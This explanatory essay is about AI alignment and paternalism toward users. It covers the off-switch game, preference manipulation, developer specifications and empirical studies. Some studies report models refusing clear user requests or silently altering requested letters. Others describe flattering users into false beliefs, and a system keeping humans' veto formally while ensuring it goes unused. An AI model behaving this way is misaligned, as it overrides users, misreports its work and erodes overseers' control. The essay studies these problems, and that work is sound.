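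Designers settle much of this question in advance when they choose the system's aims. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the right aims.

### From instructions to moral values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets, which would lead the assistant to treat the woman's request differently.

| Target | What the assistant might do when she says "Cancel the physiotherapist" |
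|---|---|
| Instructions | Cancels every future visit, because she didn't say which one |
| Intentions | Cancels only this week's visit, because she has a friend coming to lunch |
| Revealed preferences | Leaves the visit in place for now, because she usually cancels on Monday and rebooks on Tuesday morning |
| Informed preferences | Keeps the visit, because she would want it if she knew how fast leg muscles weaken |
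| Well-being | Keeps the visit even if she knows that and still doesn't want it, because exercise is good for her |
| Moral values | Does whatever it morally ought to do, which could mean keeping the visit for her son's sake or cancelling it because the decision is hers |

An AI system can be designed to follow a person's instructions, to do what she would want if she were better informed, or to promote her well-being. Each of these targets gives the system more room than the last to override her while still doing what its designers intended. She can easily check whether the system followed her instructions, but not whether it did what a better-informed version of her would want, because there is no such person to ask.

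Designers have good reasons to build systems that go beyond instructions, though. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In a boat-racing game, a program that aimed for the highest score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that follows people's intentions avoids such mistakes, but what people intend can still be based on false beliefs or harm them.

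Revealed preferences, which the system infers from behaviour, are no safer. A smoker's purchases reveal a preference for cigarettes, even though smoking is harmful. Gabriel adds that many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and that everyday behaviour shows little about what someone would want in an emergency. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because people click on things that do them no good.

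To work out people's informed preferences, a designer has to correct the preferences he observes, so he must decide what counts as an error. Some people would choose to harm themselves even with perfect information. Some philosophers therefore hold that certain ends are also irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ones.

Gabriel thinks well-being is less controversial, since most people accept that health, shelter and relationships are part of it. He treats harm to people's interests as a rough limit on what AI systems may do. But this agreement doesn't help much with paternalism. The woman and her son agree that her health and her home are good for her, but disagree about which she should risk for the other.

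Moral values could give the system more or less room to override her. Under Mill's principle that people should be free unless they harm others, for example, the assistant would cancel the visit. Gabriel prefers moral values as the target because moral principles can combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct the system within fixed limits. Since people reasonably disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles rather than to discover the true ones. A company's bad choice may affect millions of users in the same way, while a son's affects only his mother.

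### Wishes that nobody has yet

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea of informed preferences much further in a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

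Acting on what a person would want if they knew more is sensible help in a simple case. Suppose a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the helper knows the diamond is in box B and gives him that one. He will agree as soon as he opens it. But the more an AI system changes about a person when it imagines what she would want, the less likely she is to recognise the result. A woman might learn that a wiser version of herself has no interest in her house, her street or her choir. If the system extrapolated everybody's wishes in this way, it could carry out a wish that no living person had or would accept as their own.

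People often grow into values they once rejected. A boy of fifteen may be appalled by the man he will be at forty, and the man may still be wiser. This is a fair reason not to treat recognition as proof of what is good for someone. However, the boy lives through the changes and can resist them along the way, while a system that extrapolated a person's later values and acted on them would skip that process. If both a correct extrapolation and a badly mistaken one would look strange to everyone alive, nobody could tell which they had been given. Requiring people to recognise the result would rule out some real improvements, but would also give them a way to catch mistakes.

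*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) groups Yudkowsky's proposal with others that treat one version of a person's preferences as correct, and objects that somebody first has to decide which version that is. Desire theories of welfare don't support the proposal either, because according to Crisp they count only desires that people actually have.

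### Why an uncertain system should allow a veto

A system can have a reason to defer even if it aims only at a person's good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot does not know *U*, the action's value to her, which may be positive or negative.

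1. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*].
2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
3. If it waits and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The expected value is therefore E[max(*U*, 0)].
4. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative.
5. If the robot thinks that *U* could be positive and could be negative, waiting is strictly better.

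She stops only the actions that would have made her worse off, so the robot loses nothing by letting her stop it.

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to book the woman a month in the care home, and that nobody can undo the booking. With invented numbers, the month is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the assistant books it without asking, the expected value is

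0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

If it asks her and she judges perfectly, she accepts only the good month, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs a fifth of the time in either direction, she accepts four fifths of the good months and a fifth of the bad ones:

0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2.

Now suppose the assistant wrongly puts the probability of a good month at 0.95.

| What the assistant does | True expected value | What the overconfident assistant expects |
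|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Asks someone who judges perfectly | 6 | 9.5 |
| Asks someone who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

The overconfident assistant would still defer to a perfect judge. But it expects 8.5 from overriding the woman and only 7.4 from asking her, so it books the month, even though the true expected value of booking is −2. Her occasional errors give it a reason to override her only because it is overconfident. With the correct probability, asking her is better than doing nothing as long as she errs less than about 43 per cent of the time, but with its inflated probability the assistant would ask her only if she erred less than about 10 per cent.

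Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

*π*(*U*) is the probability that she allows an action worth *U*, and *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that she reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions depend closely on what is good for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she reversed its decisions at random.

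The original analysis of the off-switch game applies its formula for when a robot should defer to people who err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's best choice then depends on five statistics.

The model does not support deferring to everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge whether something has gone wrong. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is unaffected.

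Designers also can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. A system that is less confident than its evidence warrants will be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her interests. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. An assistant that can read all the woman's messages may therefore have less reason to ask her anything.

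Even when the assistant defers, Groll would find its reason inadequate. Like the doctor who let Bob refuse his feeding tube, it treats the person's refusal only as evidence about what is good for her, and it would stop deferring if it had better evidence. A designer who thinks the decision belongs to the person has to add a separate rule that the assistant must not act against her competent refusal in matters of her own life, whatever value it expects from doing so.

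### When the system's picture of her is incomplete

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that learns a person's preferences from her orders. If she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, a system that infers those preferences correctly can serve them better than one that always obeys. The more often she errs, the more the system can eventually gain by disobeying, though it learns more slowly because her orders are a less reliable guide.

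This result depends on the system having the right model of her. Suppose the woman can sleep on the ground floor, on the first floor or in the attic. The ground floor is the safest and warmest, the attic is the least safe and the coldest, and the first floor is exactly halfway between them on both counts. She tells the assistant to have her new bed delivered to the first floor because she can see the street from there.

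If the assistant's model covers only safety and warmth, the assistant can't explain her order. Someone who wanted both would choose downstairs and someone who disliked both would choose the attic, but no weighting of the two makes the first floor the best choice. The assistant therefore treats her order as a mistake and sends the bed downstairs. It would do so even if its figures on falls were perfectly accurate.

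In simulations by Milli and colleagues, systems that left out considerations that mattered to the person obeyed too little, and could do worse than a system that always obeyed. Systems that included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who doesn't know what matters to someone should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

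A system can also test its model of the person's preferences. During a trial period, it obeys every order and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain that order. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something the person cares about, and it should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this test improved the results when considerations were missing and did no harm otherwise. Similarly, if the woman's son can't think of any sensible reason for half of what she wants, he should suspect that he doesn't know her well enough to decide for her.

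The test can't detect every gap, because an incomplete model may explain her orders incorrectly. The simulations also treated her preferences as fixed and each decision as independent. But the recommendation to err on the side of obedience does not depend on the exact figures. It fits the earlier model of facts and values, in which the son's better knowledge of falls could not make up for his errors about what his mother valued.

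### When the system can change what she wants

Training an AI system to do whatever people approve of may not avoid these guesses, because the system can influence what they approve of. Carroll and colleagues model this influence by letting a person's preferences change in response to what the system does.

In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and gives being shown one a rating of −100. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100. After three, the total is +100, so a system that adds up his ratings will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that uses only his final opinion will convert him even if it shows him just one, because he will be a convert when he judges it.

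Carroll and colleagues compare the first system to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. They compare the second to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers they have already read. A chatbot can earn better ratings by giving better answers, but also by flattering people or hiding information from them. Because these comparisons are simplified, they identify an incentive to manipulate users but do not prove that every such system does so.

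If the system instead went by what Bob wanted at the start, and he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one even if he later began to have doubts. Going by a person's original wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

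A stricter rule would let the system influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of handling changing preferences and find that each one either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be very useful. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

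We can't distinguish manipulation from education by the mathematics alone. Suppose the woman hates the physiotherapist's exercises at first and later comes to value them. Her ratings could follow the same pattern as Bob's, but most people would welcome the change. The difference is in how the change comes about, including whether she knows what is happening and can stop.

This also weakens the argument from the off switch, which assumes that her veto reflects what is good for her. Suppose the assistant mentions her falls every morning until she is so frightened of the stairs that she agrees to anything. She will then accept the month in the care home whether it is good or bad for her, so asking her is worth −2, the same as not asking. If the assistant's designers count only her approval, they will record a success every time. Her agreement is better evidence that the move is good for her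 if she gave it before the assistant started trying to persuade her, and after someone else had given her the case against it.

### What current proposals would cost

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational systems designed to seem like advisers should meet the standard of a fiduciary, someone such as a doctor or lawyer who has a legal duty to act in another person's best interests. In practice, the companies that make the systems would bear the duty. An assistant would have to protect its user's private information and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, an assistant whose maker took money from payday lenders would have to say so when a user asked for advice about a small-business loan.

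The main drawback for companies is that an assistant that tells people they are wrong may be less popular and less used, at least in the short run. The woman could benefit greatly, because the assistant could not secretly steer her towards a care home that paid the assistant's maker a commission. But a duty to serve her best interests does not in itself require the assistant to accept her refusal. Erickson's examples of fiduciaries include both doctors, whose adult patients may refuse treatment, and parents, who often overrule their children.

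Erickson wants the system to be an adviser, not a moral authority. It could give someone information about vaping along with a warning, but would refuse to help with self-harm. For cases in between, he suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or builds up slowly, and whether it affects other people. These are sensible questions, but they leave open who should decide when the user and the system answer them differently.

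In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. For them, flourishing includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, though they accept that it varies between people and cultures. They warn that such a system could become paternalistic if its designers build in hidden values and steer users towards them. They propose that users choose the goals, and contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to hold her to her own larger aims, with "technocratic imposition", in which others set those aims for her.

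Consent given in advance leads back to the problem of Ulysses. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. If it obeys, the arrangement was of little use to her, but if it refuses, it overrides what she says she wants now. One compromise would be to let her cancel the arrangement at any time, with the change taking effect the next day. She would sometimes miss a burger she had every right to eat, but her original instruction would not bind her permanently.

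Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, is more wary of any steering. He accepts that people without help may be unable to cope with the number and difficulty of their choices, but worries that constant steering may lead them to live by priorities that are no longer their own, a danger he calls "autocomplete for life". He thinks AI makes nudging much more worrying because it could shape the choices of whole populations without their noticing.

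Koralus proposes that AI systems should ask questions that help people think, as Socrates did. The assistant might ask the woman whether she wants to skip one visit or stop altogether, and what she would need to be able to do by the spring. These questions leave the decision with her, and they could uncover a reason the assistant would not have guessed, such as that the physiotherapist is rough with her bad shoulder.

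But questions take time, and people who use an assistant because they have too many decisions to make may not want more. A question can also be an attempt to change someone's mind, as in "Are you sure you want to risk another fall?" And someone too feverish to know where she is needs an ambulance, not questions. Asking questions is therefore a good default when the person is competent and has time to think, but not in an emergency.

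None of these proposals protects people's control if the system values that control only as a means to their welfare. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a system with a settled goal of human welfare would need people to flourish but not necessarily to remain in charge. It could leave them the formal power to stop it while making sure they never used that power. The argument is theoretical, and Clark limits it to systems that see no value in being corrected. It also doesn't apply in the same way if people's control over their lives is itself part of the goal, or a limit on how the system may pursue it.

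A designer who adds such a limit has to accept that some people will be worse off because the system obeyed them. When the woman asks to cancel her physiotherapist, the assistant may ask whether she means only this week and tell her that she is likely to lose strength in her legs if she stops. If she still wants to cancel, it should cancel, even if its prediction is right.

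## How do today's AI systems treat their users' choices?

An AI assistant that classes a user's choice as a mistake can fail her in two opposite ways. Suppose a woman tells it to cancel her physiotherapist. It might keep the booking without telling her, which overrides her for her own good. Or it might cancel, tell her that she knows her own body best, and leave out what her medical letters say about her legs, which pleases her but leaves her worse off. Correcting one failure can cause the other, because a company that trains its assistant to stand up to users may end up with one that won't let them change their minds.

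### What developers ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The text Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the programmer's way. Claude should also consider a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Together, these passages suggest that if a user asks Claude to cancel something and doing so could harm her health, Claude should warn her and then cancel it.

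Anthropic asks Claude to balance five things: the user's immediate wishes, her deeper aims, her unstated standards, her autonomy and her wellbeing. It doesn't rank them, which leaves harder cases unsettled. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, though it grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. It also worries that a model trained always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping her, like a social worker who recommends a care home because she fears an inquiry.

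Users' reliance on AI calls for the most difficult judgement. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. A user who relies on Claude for emotional support should get it, along with some sign that Claude cares about her having other people to turn to. But the model has to estimate what she would endorse on reflection, which brings back all the difficulties with informed preferences.

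Companies that build products on Claude also give it instructions, which their customers may not see. These instructions can restrict what Claude does for customers if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. Users keep some protections that the companies can't remove. Still, an assistant could respect every choice the woman makes after a company has limited her options.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who speaks up when a decision seems to conflict with someone's broader goals but respects the decision once it is final. This gives much the same answer as Anthropic's text in the physiotherapist example. Under either document, the model still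 has to judge whether the woman has really made up her mind and is in a fit state to do so.

### Rerouting people in distress

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages to a different model when its software detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. The company argued that its slower reasoning models applied its safety rules more consistently. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, and people in a crisis may well talk for hours. Many users objected that ChatGPT switched models without asking, sometimes after an ordinary mention of sadness, and that OpenAI was treating paying adults like children.

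A soft paternalist could defend rerouting a suicidal user, who may not be choosing freely. The interference is also slight, since it changes which model answers but leaves the user free to do as she likes. Rerouting is harder to defend when a widow mentions that she misses her husband. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked, but a user has to suspect a switch before she thinks to ask. A visible notice would have resolved much of the complaint and would have been easy to add.

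In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 65 to 80 per cent less often in several kinds of sensitive conversation. The company set the standard and did the grading. More importantly, the figure measures only the answers, so readers can't tell from it whether fewer users came to harm or whether some stopped confiding in anyone.

Some critics think protective measures like this can backfire. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that users who can't get emotional conversation on a regulated service may move to unsupervised models instead of finding a person to talk to. A colder system can also hurt people whose distress comes partly from others not believing them. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which companion chatbots supported isolated users and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students.

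Xu and colleagues are equally critical of special rules for vulnerable groups. They imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask whether the rules for the old, the ill or the isolated should apply. If a company applies the strictest rule each time, the people with the most troubles get the most restrictions. They would have systems respond to what is happening in a conversation and drop the extra caution once it has passed. Rerouting single messages comes fairly close to that, whatever its other faults. They make an exception for children, because a chatbot could shape what a child expects from relationships without any sign in the conversation. However, they haven't tested whether their approach protects people better.

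### When a user changes direction

The woman may have told her assistant for months how much she values her exercises. If she then asks it to cancel them, her instruction conflicts with what it has learned about her. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six models in a similar position.

Each model talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee called Alex. Depending on the conversation, the executive defended the decision, wavered, or came to regret it. He then asked for a letter that went against what he had said. If he had defended the decision or wavered, the letter was to offer Alex reinstatement. If he had come to regret it, the letter was to announce that Alex would not return. Yang ran this 45 times with each model.

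| Model | Wrote the letter | Letters with changes nobody had requested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

When Yang made the same requests without any earlier conversation, the five models he could test wrote all 130 letters, so the refusals weren't simply objections to the letters themselves. Having an opinion doesn't explain the refusals either. When asked afterwards whether the executive should hear anything else before acting, the models gave a view based on the conversation in 268 of 270 cases. GPT-5.5 gave one every time, even though it had written every letter.

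In 38 of the 41 cases where Claude didn't write the letter, it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. It might have written the letter if he had asked again, so it would be too harsh to say it overrode him in all of these cases. A good secretary might also question such a sudden change of mind. But the executive had given a clear instruction, and he shouldn't have to satisfy his assistant before it acts. The letters also affected Alex, so some of Claude's resistance may have had little to do with the executive's own good.

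DeepSeek's model rarely withheld the letter, but it often added apologies or self-blame that the executive hadn't asked for. Yang found a more serious alteration in a second scenario. A founder talked through plans to sell shares to the public, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or a delay.

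Yang then studied how people react to such an email, using 360 American adults and an assistant whose replies he had written beforehand. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a young company and wrote a letter supporting it with the assistant's help. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For some participants, the assistant wrote a letter suspending the investment instead. These participants could read the whole letter before sending it, but nothing marked the change.

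| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Wrote a suspension letter | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing earlier conversations | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |

People who got the wrong letter were no more likely than those with an obedient assistant to think that the assistant had questioned their decision (average ratings of 2.57 and 2.52 on a seven-point scale). Eleven of the 45 who sent the suspension letter said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now wanted to suspend, but Yang asked them only after they had sent it, so they may have changed their minds before sending the letter or merely gone along with what they had done.

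The money was imaginary, and many participants weren't firmly committed to their decision. Even with the obedient assistant, 43.3 per cent ended up preferring suspension. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would send the wrong letter to their own bank. It does show that counting finished tasks or complaints would miss this kind of overriding. Asking permission also had a drawback, since fewer people finished the task when the assistant offered its opinion first. Some who stopped may have had good reason to, but a question can discourage people even if it leaves them free to go on.

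People may have similar trouble spotting interference in everyday life. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about assistants that took more or less initiative in 23 everyday situations. They broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism, which here seems to mean milder forms of initiative rather than Feinberg's view. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, but didn't always think this reduced their autonomy. Designers therefore shouldn't rely on users to report every case in which an assistant takes over.

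### Robots that help disabled people

If a phone assistant won't book a taxi, the user can still call one herself. But if a feeding robot decides that a person who can't use her arms has had enough cake, she can't feed herself, so the refusal has much the same effect as taking the plate away.

People may also be more likely to do what a machine tells them when it has a physical body. *RESPONSIBLE PERSONALISATION* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites healthcare research in which people followed instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet, and trusted the robot more. But other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker or an on-screen version of the robot.

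Andriella and colleagues list the erosion of autonomy among the main risks of robots that adapt themselves to a particular person. They contrast this adaptation with customisation, in which the user sets the robot's behaviour herself. Customisation keeps her in control, but it takes time and confidence that some people don't have. A robot could reduce the work by suggesting settings for her to accept or reject.

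Disabled people don't always want a robot to do as much as it can. In a small 2012 study, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues gave people with spinal cord injuries a robotic arm. The arm took less effort to use when it worked mostly on its own, but people who steered it themselves were more satisfied, so designers can't rely on effort alone to tell which version people will like more.

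### Scoring support for agency

In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own futures. They had an AI model write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six kinds of assistant behaviour, and sent all 3,000 to 20 assistants released in 2024 and 2025. Another model graded the replies. The averages below are percentages of the maximum score.

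| What the imaginary user does | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8 |
| States an unusual value that conflicts with, for example, earning more | Helping on the user's own terms | 41.6 |
| Includes a false claim in a long paragraph | Correcting it | 30.7 |
| Asks the assistant to make an important life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 38.7 |
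| Asks for help with learning, but not for the answer | Guiding the user without giving the answer away | 30.5 |
| Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the assistant's limits | 37.2 |

These scores mix up the two failures. An assistant that leaves a false claim uncorrected may be pleasing the user in a way that harms her. One that gives the answer to a student who asked for hints is ignoring his request, even if the answer is meant to help. An assistant can also earn points by refusing a request. A user who asks an assistant to choose between two jobs may be delegating the decision, as many patients do, rather than giving up control. Sturgeon and colleagues have good reason to want caution here, because the assistant knows very little about her life. Still, a refusal goes against her wishes, so it is odd to count it simply as support for her agency.

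Anthropic's models had the best overall score, partly because they usually left important decisions to the user and declined close relationships. But they did worst at accepting unusual values, scoring 23.3 per cent against 56.2 per cent for Meta's. If a user cared more about palindromic numbers than money, a Claude model was therefore more likely to steer her back towards money. A Claude model also withheld the most letters in Yang's study, but the studies' models and tasks were too different to establish a general tendency.

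People disagree about what supporting agency involves. When 468 people graded 900 of the replies, each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The grading model's agreement was higher, at 0.58. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models by one set of standards, but they can't show that those standards are right.

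Small changes to a user's message could also make an assistant behave worse. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9 per cent for asking about missing information, while most of the 20 assistants scored under 10. Its score fell after almost any addition to the message, even a request to act as a helpful assistant.

### Pleasing users to their cost

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the person valued or did next.

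Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which involved false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

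Users had usually asked for the responses they got. In conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, Claude most often confirmed something the user already suspected, such as a plot against them, and the user built on it. Other users asked whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave a firm verdict without having heard from the partner. Many asked for messages to send to a lover or relative and seemed to send them word for word. None of this is paternalism, because Claude didn't interfere with what users wanted, though a friend who cared about them might have disagreed much sooner.

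Some users came back to report the consequences. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. A typical complaint was "It wasn't me". In 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. Sharma and colleagues treat both figures as minimums because most people who regret following advice have no reason to tell the adviser.

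They also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, and often said they regretted it, got a smaller share than average. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that users notice.

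People who rate a conversation may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. They may also have wanted someone else to decide. But the result supports Carroll and colleagues' worry that a system trained on approval could learn to please people in ways that harm them.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in one of Anthropic's preference models, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and that developers use to train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the program pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as random picks would have been, so it neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

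Such conversations made up a growing share of those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The figures also depend on classifications by another Claude model. In a test, more than 95 per cent of its classifications were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

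### Skills that people stop using

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. A sailor with satellite navigation may be just as able to get where he wants to go, even if he can no longer navigate by the stars. Their view is reasonable as long as the satellite navigation keeps working.

Doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel are a more serious case. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. If the software caused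 the drop, doctors used to its help were missing adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred when they worked without it.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. It included only 19 doctors, all experienced, and covered only a few months. It also doesn't show whether their skill would have recovered after a month without the software. The study is a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but weak evidence that they lose skill permanently.

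A school experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish students and gave some of them a chatbot for mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but in a later exam without chatbots they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. However, it withheld what many students would have asked for, which is easier to justify with schoolchildren than with a woman who only wants her bank letter written.

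### The years after the conversation

None of these studies followed anyone for long. Sharma and colleagues had access only to single conversations, Sturgeon and colleagues used imaginary users, and half of Yang's participants finished within about 16 minutes. The possible harm in the Cambridge-Somerville programme became apparent only after thirty years.

Companies could learn more about the effects of rerouting messages without withholding help from anyone at random. A program that detects distress has to give each message a score and reroute those above a threshold. People just above the threshold should be very similar to people just below it, so a later difference between the two groups would probably come from the rerouting. A year later, the company would have to ask both groups, with their consent, how they were doing, because someone who has stopped seeing her friends or climbing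 her stairs may never mention it to her assistant.
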